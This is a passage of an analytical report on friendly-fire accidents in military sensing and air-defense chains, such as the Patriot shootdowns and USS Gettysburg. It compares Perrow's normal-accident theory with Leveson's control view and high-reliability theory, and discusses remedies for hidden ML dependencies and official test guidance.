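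The timing supports them, at least after the first shot. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025) puts 92 seconds between the shots, although Shukla's timeline suggests about 40. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group's watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. WHRO also reports that the cruiser nearly fired on a third aircraft before someone aboard shouted "abort". A person therefore stopped a mistaken engagement that the equipment had not prevented.

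A sensor test would have missed much of this. *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Shukla notes that its crew had a few printed slides from the briefing for that day's strike, but not the plan for the defending fighters. A good map would include that plan, because the crew needed it to know which aircraft to expect. But some of the operators had been on duty for more than nine hours, and an assessor cannot tell from a map whether an officer will question the captain at 2 a.m. local time. Only joint exercises with realistic faults could test that.

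### The 2026 shootdowns

In 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* speculated that AI may have been involved, but left open whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery had fired. Investigators appear not to have published findings on the cause of this incident or of the shootdown of an American F-16 in the same year, so neither case can yet count as evidence for or against the method.

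### Perrow's explanation and Ding's

Hawley calls incidents like the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, because the system's characteristics make unexpected interactions inevitable. In *Machine Failing*, which also covers the Patriot failure at Dhahran, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces the cause much further back, to the way armed forces acquire software. They settle the requirements early and give users too little influence over development, so dangerous mismatches remain until a war exposes them.

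Much of Hawley's evidence fits Ding's explanation better. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about automated air defense, and after the 2003 shootdowns a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Similar incidents had occurred in operational tests. Hawley also describes military acquisition as an "irreversible waterfall", in which most serious testing comes when a system is nearly finished and there is rarely time or money to redesign it. Shootdowns that he predicted eleven years earlier are hard to call unexpected, although he says his field can predict the kinds of error much better than their timing or number.

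The false tracks also support Ding, if Riggs's account is right. Crews in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, and an officer in Kuwait wrote daily reports about them for higher command. Yet this evidence suggests that collecting complaints is not enough. Many exercises had also revealed the weakness of Mode 4 IFF, but no one had the authority and money to act on the reports before the next engagement.

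Perrow's explanation is strongest for the order to make the launchers ready. Commanders had improvised the standby rule within days, in response to an accident. The officer at the command center either did not know how the rule interacted with the automatic mode or forgot under pressure. No acquisition program could have planned for that rule. However, Hawley notes that the automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an engagement, which may be why commanders resorted to putting the launchers on standby. The operators' limited control was a design choice made decades earlier, and Hawley's team had advised, before the Patriot entered service, against using the mode for ordinary air threats.

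Perrow's account of time pressure also fits the 2003 shootdowns better than the 2024 case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and allowing more time would have had drawbacks. After the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot engagement, which Hawley considers often too slow against ballistic missiles. In 2024, the strike group had time to stop *Gettysburg*'s second shot but did not.

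Neither explanation accounts for everything. Communications equipment that was still in transit is a logistics problem, and an exhausted crew that had rarely trained with its carrier would have been dangerous even with perfect software. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the *Gettysburg* report, wrote that he had failed to assess the "total risk accumulated" in the strike group. He meant the combined risk from the condition of its equipment and the proficiency of its crews. An assessor who looks only at how components interact would miss the crews' proficiency.

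Ding's explanation is more useful to an assessor because it identifies records to look for. Before approving a chain, the assessor can ask for the crews' fault logs, exercise reports and complaints, and check whether the developers received each one and what they did about it. Any fault that crews routinely clear by restarting the equipment deserves particular attention, because the resets on *Gettysburg* kept the IFF running but hid its condition from the people who depended on it.

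## Deciding whether a hidden dependency is a Perrow-type interaction

Hawley could call the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents because they had already happened, but an assessor has to classify a dependency before anyone is hurt. The assessor therefore has to turn Perrow's definitions into questions that can be answered by asking designers and crews and by running tests.

### Five questions

- Did the designers plan for this sequence, and does the crew remember it?
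- Can operators see the sequence and quickly understand it while it is happening?
- Does it join components that the design treats as separate?
- Does it take more than one failure to cause harm?
- Is there time to stop it?

A sequence of events is complex in Perrow's sense if operators cannot follow it as it happens and either designers did not plan it or the crew has forgotten it. Links between separate parts make such sequences more likely. The need for several failures is a sign of a system accident, and a lack of time to respond is a sign of tight coupling.

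The question about failures needs care, because a chain can go wrong even when every part works. Nancy Leveson, who tested the 27 anti-missile programs with John Knight, has made this argument against Perrow. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) cites the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs, engines and software all met their requirements. Unfolding the landing legs produced a false signal of a kind that was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines during the descent.

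Perrow defines accidents in terms of failures, so a strict reading would exclude the Polar Lander and most cases of entanglement. In the table below, a component fails whenever it produces something that a later component cannot handle, even if the first component meets its own specification. Perrow's definition also requires damage to the system itself, so, as Leveson and colleagues point out, hundreds of people could die without it counting as an accident. An assessor should therefore treat friendly aircraft as part of the system.

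| Dependency | Planned for? | Visible to the crew? | Joins separate parts? | Needs more than one failure? | Time to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Rarely | No | Usually not; the parts are neighbors | No; one improved component can be enough | Weeks if a test finds it, seconds in an engagement |
| Correction cascade | Each correction, but not the stack | No | No | No; one repair can be enough | Usually |
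| Undeclared consumer | No | No | Yes | Usually; a value changes meaning and its user does not check | Depends on what the consumer does |
| Double counting | As a known hazard, but often not on the actual route | No; it looks like growing certainty | Yes, across a network | Yes; the first report must also be wrong | Seconds to minutes |
| Loop through the world | No | Only as odd behavior by others | Yes | No; a small disturbance can be enough | Seconds for radars, months for training data |
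| Shared error | As a known hazard, but often not the actual cause | No; the checks agree | Yes | Yes, though one cause can produce them all | Seconds |

Crews can rarely see any of these dependencies, so visibility does little to distinguish them. It is more useful to ask whether engineers planned the dependency and how much time there is to correct a problem. Correction cascades are the weakest candidates for Perrow's category, because engineers added each correction on purpose and can usually undo the change that causes trouble. An undeclared consumer that influences a decision to fire is a much stronger candidate.

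The table gives only typical answers, and a real chain may differ. Double counting on a route by which a report returns to its ship is complex if the crew has never heard of the route, but not if engineers have mapped it and the display marks returned reports. Similarly, the Patriot's designers presumably knew what automatic mode would do once a launcher was ready, but the interaction was apparently complex for the officer who gave the order to make one ready in 2003.

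An assessor can measure visibility and time together by setting off a dependency in a simulator without warning the crew and timing how long they take to explain what is happening. If they need five minutes and an engagement allows one, they cannot be relied on to intervene in time. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the time between a failure and its correction as a key part of risk. On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange readings, even though the astronauts had felt the explosion.

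### Which debts need a software update

One objection to the comparison with Perrow is that it mixes two subjects. Sculley and colleagues wrote mostly about the cost of changing software, while Perrow wrote about accidents in running systems. If the objection is right, a ministry that freezes its software has little to fear from hidden technical debt.

| Dependency | What sets it off when software changes | What sets it off in a frozen chain |
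|---|---|---|
| Correction cascade | Repairing one of the stacked models | Very little |
| Training-data loop | Retraining on the chain's own finds | Nothing until the next retraining |
| Undeclared consumer | Recalibrating a score | A value that changes meaning in use, such as a reused track number |
| Entanglement | Replacing a component | New weather, clutter or traffic |
| Double counting | Installing a different fusion program | A link that returns a ship's own report |
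| Loop between radars | Making one unit respond more strongly | Moving units closer together |
| Shared error | Retraining two checks on the same data | Any input that both checks find difficult |

The objection holds for correction cascades and training-data loops, and largely for undeclared consumers, but not for the others. Suppose two air-defense units each raise their radar activity by 0.6 for every unit of increase they sense from the other. A disturbance at one unit grows to about 1.6 times its original size and then stops growing. If a third identical unit arrives, each unit responds to two neighbors, so the combined response is 1.2 and the activity grows until it reaches some limit, even though nobody has changed any code.

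The objection is also right about the source of the operational dangers. The dependencies that most resemble Perrow's interactions are double counting and shared errors. Sculley and colleagues do not include double counting in their list of debts, and they mention shared errors only in passing. Engineers knew about both from data fusion and redundant software long before they trained components on data.

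A problem introduced by a change can also later contribute to an accident in operation. At Three Mile Island, as Scharre recounts, moisture from a leaky seal reached an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that were cooling the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed. A repair tag for another system covered the light that would have revealed this, and the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve. It had done no harm until the main pumps stopped. A ranking tool could likewise misinterpret recalibrated scores without anyone noticing until an airliner and a military aircraft next appear together.

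The rest of the chain can still change after the software is frozen, because crews move radars, join new data links and change their rules. The standby rule that caused trouble for the Patriot crews in 2003 was a change of procedure, which a software freeze would not have prevented.

### The case that Perrow's theory fits

Scharre applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in general. He argues that even a very unlikely failure becomes almost certain with enough use, and he points to the millions of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft. This is just as true of the simplest fault. If one transponder in a million failed and nothing else were wrong, enough flights would still produce an accident. Perrow's claim is about how failures combine, which doesn't depend on the number of flights.

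Scharre's argument about foresight is better. The Fukushima nuclear plant had defenses against earthquakes, floods and power cuts. In 2011, an earthquake cut the grid power, and then a wave more than 40 feet high came over the plant's 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. Higher walls would have helped, but someone would first have had to imagine the power cut and the flood happening together. Scharre says people in other organizations that took safety seriously could also have prevented their disasters if they had anticipated them.

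*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, is more directly relevant to trained sensing. It argues that hidden interactions can create feedback loops that operators can only infer, and may not believe in if the loops don't fit their picture of the system. Machine learning adds to the danger because engineers cannot formally prove how a trained network will behave and have only crude ways to examine what it has learned. The report gives the example, which it notes may be apocryphal, of a model that seemed to recognize tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

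UNIDIR also calls machine-learning systems tightly coupled because many consist of a single opaque network. Opacity adds to a system's complexity by making it hard to understand, but it does not determine how long a crew has to intervene, which is a matter of coupling.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, covers machine learning broadly and perception only in passing. He thinks many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, especially in war, where speed is an advantage and data are unreliable. He adds that nobody may know what a near miss looks like in an opaque system, so operators lose their best chance to learn before a disaster. In sensing, for example, if two classifiers agree on a wrong label and the crew happens not to fire, there may be nothing to report.

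Maas makes an exception for decisions that people carry out slowly, because those people have time to notice errors. By that standard, Perrow's theory fits a missile-defense battery much better than it fits a model that sorts satellite images for analysts to study over several days.

The most detailed account of trained components feeding one another is about language systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) explain that machine translation once ran in separate steps, each with a check that could stop an error from spreading. A single network now does the whole job without those checks. Replacing a separate detector and tracker with one model also removes such checks. Bianchi and colleagues thought at the time that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected models to one another. By coupling they mainly mean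 that one component's errors spread to others, which is close to Sculley's meaning. As a safeguard, they suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm an action, which provides the slack Perrow had in mind.

Arguments about "autonomous" weapons may not apply to weapons that use trained models. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) generally uses "autonomous systems" to mean older systems that follow rules written by people. Such systems often do poorly in situations their rules do not cover. A trained classifier has no written rules for an assessor to compare with the situation.

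All four works that make the case for Perrow's theory also apply it to accidents he excluded. Scharre and Maas each count the *Challenger* disaster as a normal accident, and Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. UNIDIR uses both disasters to support the claim that such accidents are inevitable.

### Leveson's criticism

Such disagreements would be expected if Perrow's categories are as loose as Leveson and colleagues think. They write that Perrow defines complexity and coupling only vaguely and assigns them to whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. They do accept that both properties make accidents more likely, and that redundancy often helps less than expected.

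Perrow's chart also predicts accident rates badly. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its most dangerous corner, but when Leveson and colleagues were writing, no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining is low on the chart despite its long record of accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some positions from how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular.

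The five questions avoid part of this problem because they concern one dependency in one design. The answers could still be circular if the assessor gave them after seeing a bad test result, so two assessors should answer the questions separately before testing. If the two often disagree about what a crew can "quickly understand", Leveson's criticism applies to the questions too.

Leveson and colleagues instead explain accidents in terms of control. A safe system places constraints on its parts, such as the rule that pilots in a combat zone must be able to tell hostile targets from friendly ones. The people and machines that enforce these constraints each rely on a model of the process they control. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, often because that model no longer matches the process.

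This describes entanglement better than Perrow's theory does, because it doesn't require any part to fail. The tracker's 3-in-5 rule, for example, depended on the old detector's error rate, and the operators aboard *Gettysburg* assumed that their IFF worked. An assessor can write down what each component depends on, what each person assumes about the rest of the system, and what would reveal that one of these assumptions had become false. However, someone can say after any accident that control was inadequate, so the list of constraints tests a chain only if it was written beforehand.

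### High-reliability theory

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that run hazardous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They concluded that good organization can prevent the accidents Perrow considers inevitable. Dietterich (2018) summarizes their findings in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. These organizations study every near miss and become suspicious when nothing goes wrong. They seek several explanations for an odd event, keep a small group constantly aware of the whole operation, practice improvising, and let anyone halt the work.

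Dietterich, citing a later book by Scharre, reports that the US Navy adopted these practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* disaster. Yet the crew of *Gettysburg*, also an Aegis cruiser, kept resetting the IFF without telling the strike group, contrary to the practice of studying every near miss. This is a reason not to assume that good habits will last for decades, though it does not refute the theory, since the crew was not behaving as a high-reliability organization.

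Leveson and colleagues doubt that the findings apply to complex weapons. The carriers operated in peacetime, when they could delay flights, and their technology changed slowly. A chain whose models need constant retraining lacks that stability. Letting any sailor abort a carrier landing works because aborting is almost always safe. Holding fire is safe if the track is a friendly aircraft but may be disastrous if it is a ballistic missile.

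In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow argues that tight coupling calls for central control, because only people at the top of an organization can see the whole system. But he argues that complex interactions call for local control, because only people on the spot can make sense of an unusual combination of small failures. He thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to have both central and local control.

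Dietterich's advice is close to Perrow's. He would not deploy AI where the people around it cannot work reliably. In 15 police deployments of face recognition in South Wales, the system correctly identified 234 people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check every alarm could perhaps use such a system safely, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed could not. A missile crew with one minute is in much the same position. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on both theories in their framework for AI risk, which seems reasonable because good habits help most when people have time to use them.

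### If a test can find it, was it inevitable?

A test that finds a dependency shows that someone could have discovered it before an accident. This seriously weakens the claim that the dependencies in a sensing chain are inevitable, because the swap tests, marked tracks and injected faults described in earlier sections exist to find such dependencies.

Scharre might reply that finding any one combination is easier than finding them all. Suppose an assessor lists 40 things that could go wrong in a chain and can run 50 tests a day. For just one type of weather and one version of the software, testing every pair would take 16 days, every group of three 198 days, and every group of four (the number of failures at Three Mile Island) five years.

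But engineers can protect a system without finding every combination. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) observes that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. It argues that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as a remedy. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or separate its parts, and several of these methods reduce complexity. The safe corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended are a protection of this kind.

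Such protections have limits, because a corridor does not help a damaged aircraft that has strayed outside it or a crew that does not know where it is. The assessor also needs to estimate how many dependencies the tests have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second, and the assessor can use the same method. Suppose one team finds 12 dependencies, and a second team, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's dependencies, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain. This is likely to be an underestimate, because both teams will tend to miss the dependencies that are hardest to find.

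A dependency that the designers know about is still complex by Perrow's definition if the crew cannot see it or has forgotten it. It stops being complex when engineers remove it or when the crew can recognize it in time.

### Replies from Perrow's side

Perrow explains the low accident rates by arguing that a catastrophe needs many conditions at once, such as a toxic release, the right wind and a sleeping town nearby. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, the US government counted 17 US releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly if the other conditions had been present. The same reasoning would apply to a wrong label on a day when no battery is ready to fire. This is a fair explanation of why disasters are rare, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a long safe period would be attributed to luck. An assessor can partly avoid this problem by counting wrong labels and unexplained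 tracks as well as shootdowns.

The success of air traffic control also fits Perrow's theory. He writes that it was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes became feasible. Dulac and colleagues agree that the safety of these loosely coupled systems seems to support him. For the most dangerous systems, Perrow's options include scaling them back or redesigning them to be more linear and more loosely coupled, which is close to what Leveson recommends. Perrow never held that every design must fail, and the two sides differ mainly about how much danger is left after a redesign.

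The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and, by Perrow's account, found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, group interests often prevented learning, and other goals took priority over safety. Leveson and colleagues note that one can read the same history as evidence of luck or of a robust system. Sagan's findings are still a strong argument against the claim that discoverable problems are preventable. Like Ding's account of military software, they explain how an organization can know about a fault for years and not fix it.

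Perrow's closest example to weapon sensing is a case studied by Scott Snook, in which two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear, the helicopters were on an announced flight plan, and the fighter pilots had flown past to look at them. The shootdown resulted from a combination of many small mistakes and mismatches between organizations. Perrow considers the hundreds of corrective steps that followed largely irrelevant. His account of the case doesn't involve trained components, so it supports the theory for friendly fire in general but doesn't show how much machine learning adds.

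On this evidence, Perrow's theory is most useful for dependencies an assessor has not found. Known dependencies are better treated as design faults, each with an owner and a remedy, and Leveson's approach is the better guide to them. Describing a known fault as a source of what Perrow calls normal accidents would give its owner an excuse not to fix it.

### Whether a chain can be free of debt

The word "debt" raises the opposite worry, because it suggests that a team could eliminate all of these problems. De Unánue and Sobrino, who write about models in public services, object to that suggestion for data dependencies and configuration problems as well as feedback loops. They say data dependencies arise because every model is tied to one organization at one moment, and configuration problems arise because building any such system involves many choices. They regard all three as "constitutive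 features of applied ML", meaning that tidying cannot remove them.

In a sensing chain, some entanglement will remain as long as engineers train components on one another, though they can measure and limit it. They can remove other technical debt completely, for example by deleting a stack of corrections and retraining the original model, or by moving an undeclared consumer onto a registered feed. Double counting is somewhere in between, because covariance intersection removes it but also ignores some real agreement.

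De Unánue and Sobrino would judge a model against what the organization does now, since no perfect alternative exists. For a weapon, this means comparing the hidden dependencies in a new chain with those in the chain it would replace. This is useful because hand-written chains have hidden dependencies too, as the Patriot did in 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft in a month. But while a public office can adopt a model that is slightly better than its old procedure and improve it later, a weapon chain that is only slightly better than the Patriot's may still be too dangerous to field.

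## Reducing hidden dependencies and testing before fielding

Engineers can often remove a dangerous dependency or limit its effects, so an assessor who finds one does not have to reject the chain. Sculley and colleagues suggested most of the remedies below for web systems.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of an upstream signal | An update that upsets components tuned to the old version | Running and testing several versions | The copy goes stale |
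| Source tags on fused data | Double counting | Space in every message | A link or program drops the tags |
| Separately trained channels | Errors that two models learn from the same labels | A second set of labeled data | Both sets omit the same conditions |
| Whole-chain regression tests | Updates that improve one component and harm the chain | People to investigate each difference | The recordings lack the condition that matters |
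| Comparing predicted labels with observed ones | A slow decline that nobody notices | Finding out what the objects really were | Analysts can confirm only the easy objects |
| Limits on automatic action | A fault that leads straight to a shot | Delay during a heavy attack | The limit interacts badly with another control |
| Fault alerts to every user | Trust in a component that has failed | The crew's attention | The component does not detect its own fault |

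With a frozen copy of the old model, the ranking tool in the earlier example would have kept reading 0.90 for the military aircraft, and the airliner would have stayed in second place. But the operator's display would have shown 0.70 for the same aircraft, so two people could have disagreed about it only because they were using different versions of the model. The old model was also not trained on aircraft types that appeared later. Each frozen copy therefore needs an expiry date by which its users must test the new version and switch to it.

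Source tags let a fusion program detect when its own data return, but complete tags grow quickly. If five ships each update a track every four seconds, a minute of tracking draws on 75 measurements, and at 8 bytes each their tags take up 600 bytes. Designers can shorten the tag to a list of contributing ships. The receiving program can then detect that two reports overlap, but not by how much, and can combine them safely with covariance intersection. It should treat untagged reports the same way, because assuming they are independent would reintroduce double counting.

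Training a second channel separately means paying for labels twice. A program can split its existing archive instead, but each model then learns from half the examples and will probably be less accurate. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for a check that makes different mistakes. The separation can also erode over the years. If an engineer repairs a weakness in one archive by copying labels from the other, that model's score improves, but the check is weaker because the two models now share labels.

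A regression test reruns old tests after a change to confirm that what used to work still does. Reviewing the results is a greater burden than running the tests. If five suppliers each update a component every week, and each update requires a 12-hour run of the full chain, the runs need 130 days of bench time a year, which is manageable. But if each run contains 50,000 objects and the outcome changes for 1 in 1,000, someone has to examine 13,000 changed outcomes a year. At ten minutes each, that is more than a full-time job for one person. A team that falls behind will be tempted to check only the average result.

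Comparing predicted labels with observed ones is simple in principle. If 5 percent of objects turn out to be hostile, the classifier should label about 5 percent hostile. Sculley and colleagues find this check surprisingly useful but concede that a model can pass it while mislabeling individual objects. True labels are also scarce in war, and the few that crews obtain come mostly from aircraft that answer IFF or broadcast their position, which are the least likely to be shot down by mistake.

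Records of friendly flights can help avoid this problem. After a mission, an air force can look up where its own aircraft flew. Analysts can match those flights to the chain's tracks and count how often it labeled a friendly aircraft hostile, whether or not anyone fired. The coalition's 41,000 flights in 2003 could have provided a lot of data for such a count. The count measures the kind of error that killed the Tornado's crew, although it comes too late to stop a shot that day and provides little information about enemy aircraft.

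Sculley and colleagues recommend limiting automatic actions, with a threshold broad enough that ordinary use does not reach it and a person investigating when the system does. A cap on the number of actions suits a program that bids for advertisements, because one bad bid does little harm, but a missile battery can cause an accident with its first shot. A limit tied to the evidence is more useful there, such as blocking automatic fire while the IFF equipment indicates a fault. The crew must then handle a real attack by hand. A limit can also backfire, as the Patriot's standby rule apparently did in 2003.

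Fault alerts about the IFF would have helped *Gettysburg*'s strike group. Each alert should go only to the users who need it, as shown on the dependency map. If 30 components each had eleven faults a day, as that ship's IFF did, sending every alert to everyone would give each user one about every four minutes. Each alert should also include the fault's consequence, for instance that a missing IFF reply currently means little, and the fusion program should stop counting missing replies until someone repairs the equipment. Some components fail without detecting the failure, as the Tornado's IFF did, so users also need a regular test signal whose absence counts as a fault.

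### Analyzing one loop with STPA

Engineers can look for dangerous dependencies on paper before they have anything to test. Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from her view that accidents result from inadequate control. The analysis starts with commands that would be unsafe, including those that a component might give while working exactly as designed. It has four steps:

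1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: each controller, the commands it gives, the process it controls and the feedback it receives.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out why a controller might do so, and write a constraint that prevents it.

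In one suitable loop, a tracker lowers the detection threshold near a track to pick up faint echoes. The loss to prevent is a shot at a friendly aircraft. The hazards are a false track that looks real and a friendly aircraft that loses its "friendly" label when its track lapses. The tracker is the controller, its command is "lower the threshold here", and its feedback is the list of detections.

| Unsafe command | What could follow |
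|---|---|
| The tracker lowers the threshold where there is no aircraft | Noise keeps a false track alive |
| It does not lower the threshold for a faint friendly aircraft | The track lapses, and the aircraft reappears as unknown |
| It lowers the threshold at the old position after the aircraft has turned | Noise pulls the track off course |
| It keeps the threshold low after the aircraft has left | A dead track survives and may attach itself to another aircraft |

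The fourth step is to identify why the tracker would lower the threshold where there is no aircraft. One reason is missing feedback. If the list of detections does not include the threshold used, the tracker treats a weak detection as a strong one. The first constraint is therefore that the detector must attach the threshold to every detection.

A second constraint could be that a new track must not survive on weak detections alone. With the earlier figures, this would cut a false track's chance of surviving three scans from 49 percent to about 6 percent. It would also cut the chance for a real aircraft's track from 99 percent to 94 percent, so the chain would lose more faint aircraft. STPA shows engineers that they have this choice to make, but it produces no probabilities, so it does not settle whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

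STPA also depends on the diagram, because analysts will not examine the commands of an undeclared consumer they have left out. They should therefore draw the diagram from the map of the chain as built, and redo the analysis when crews change their procedures. In 2003, asking when the order "bring your launchers to ready" would be unsafe could have exposed the conflict with automatic mode, but only if someone had asked within days of the new standby rule.

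### When an added check makes a chain less safe

Several of these remedies add parts to the chain. Perrow objects that each new safeguard brings new connections, and with them new ways for failures to combine. Sagan adds that people who know they have a backup may take less care, and that commanders may use the extra safety to justify more risk. The captain of USS *Sides* may be an example, because he reportedly trusted *Vincennes* to know better.

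The Pentagon accepts Perrow's point for at least one safeguard. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor continually checks whether a trained model is reliable and switches to a simpler, more dependable one if it isn't. The guidebook warns that this arrangement adds failure modes. Testers have to verify that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that the switch happens in time, that the simpler model can do the job, and that the parts do not interact harmfully. If the system hands control to a person instead, testers also have to consider that person's attention and fatigue.

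In a sensing chain, such a monitor might switch between a trained classifier and a set of written rules. If the two give different labels to an object near the limit of the classifier's training, the label could change with every switch. A component that discards an object's history when its label changes, as Uber's path predictor did, would then perform worst when the monitor switched most often.

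Sagan's objection is easier to weigh with numbers. Suppose a chain wrongly labels 20 friendly aircraft hostile, and the operator normally catches 80 percent of such errors. The team adds a monitor that removes some of these errors before they reach the operator.

| Arrangement | Errors reaching the operator | Share the operator catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 20 | 80% | 4 |
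| Monitor removes half | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Monitor removes half, and the operator relaxes | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Monitor removes half, and the operator relaxes further | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Monitor removes 90%, and the operator stops checking | 2 | 0% | 2 |

A mediocre check is the most dangerous kind when people trust it too much. A very good check is worth having even if everyone checking after it stops paying attention, at least for the errors it was built to catch. The result in the third row can also occur when the operator stays as vigilant as before. If the operator would have caught all ten errors that the monitor removes, the ten that remain are harder, and the operator catches only six of them.

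The table leaves out real threats whose correct labels the monitor rejects by mistake. If the monitor rejects 1 percent of correct missile labels, it has about a 9 percent chance of rejecting at least one in a campaign with nine missiles, as in 2003.

A check is therefore worth adding when the whole chain, with its ordinary crew, causes less harm with the check than without it. The comparison has to include the real threats the check screens out, the time it takes and any accidents it introduces. The crew should use the check for several weeks before the comparison, since they may take time to become less careful with it in place. A check does not deserve a trial if it reads the same faulty input as the component it checks, takes longer than an engagement allows, or looks the same when it has failed as when it has found nothing wrong.

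Perrow's objection is much weaker against remedies that remove something. Deleting an unused data feed or a stack of corrections leaves fewer connections that can fail, so engineers should try to remove a dependency before they build a monitor for it.

### What official guidance asks of interacting components

Armed forces distinguish developmental testing, which examines whether a system meets its contract requirements, from operational testing, which measures whether representative crews can accomplish a mission with it in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found no clear line between the two for AI, because models may keep changing after fielding. It recommended testing throughout a system's life and adding instruments to fielded systems to record how their performance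 changes. It also found that the Air Force's work on AI did not yet fully address testing whole systems, and that the Pentagon's operational-test office had issued no department-wide guidance on AI.

That office filled the gap with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December. The manual directs testers to evaluate each AI model together with the other models and components in the system, and to consider the models' combined results. Testers must keep a set of test data independent of the developers and automate regression tests as far as possible. They must also help detect changes in the incoming data promptly and support returning to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

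These rules exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a sequence of choices from its eventual success or failure, but the Department of Defense's guidebook lists automated defensive weapons among its uses. An assessor should also confirm that the manual is still current. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists a new process for setting military requirements in January 2026 and a revised acquisition instruction in April.

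The guidebook for developmental testers covers how components interact in more detail. It recommends adding AI components to a system gradually and testing after each step, because parts that work alone may behave unexpectedly together. It also summarizes test frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The office's operational-test framework calls for realistic trials from early development until after fielding, since a model may behave very differently in use than in a laboratory. The framework also acknowledges that many programs lack the time, money or staff for the wider testing that AI needs. The office concedes that testers have no off-the-shelf measure for unexpected behavior that emerges from interactions.

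The guidebook suggests that making several AI systems compatible may require training them together. Joint training could help a tracker work with its detector, but it would make a second classifier a weaker check on the first.

Britain's equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, which distinguishes what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Teams must analyze the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in its data. After an update they must test old behavior as well as new, and they must monitor performance in use. The information accompanying each model should list its dependencies and known weaknesses. JSP 936 notes that AI may operate alongside other AI, but says only that teams "should" take care that the system will still perform as required.

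JSP 936 also warns that technical debt often builds up when a team plans and writes new software while still testing earlier releases. It defines this debt as a gradual loss of design quality caused by working at speed, which is closer to Cunningham's original metaphor than to the hidden dependencies that Sculley and colleagues described.

The Ministry of Defence describes the document as an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. In a 2025 report, the ministry still called it the principal framework for adopting AI safely. A review was due by November 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry's Defence AI Centre has since added a handbook for practitioners, organised by stage of an AI system's life.

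A program could follow all of this guidance and still miss an undeclared consumer if its testers examined only the components on the official list.

### The dispute over test speed

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational tests independently of the armed services. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a new limit of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth argued that redundant functions were slowing the deployment of the best systems. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

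GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) traced the effects on the office's staffing and workload. The office had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even with fewer programs and some positions restored, the number of programs per civilian position rose from about 3 to nearly 4.

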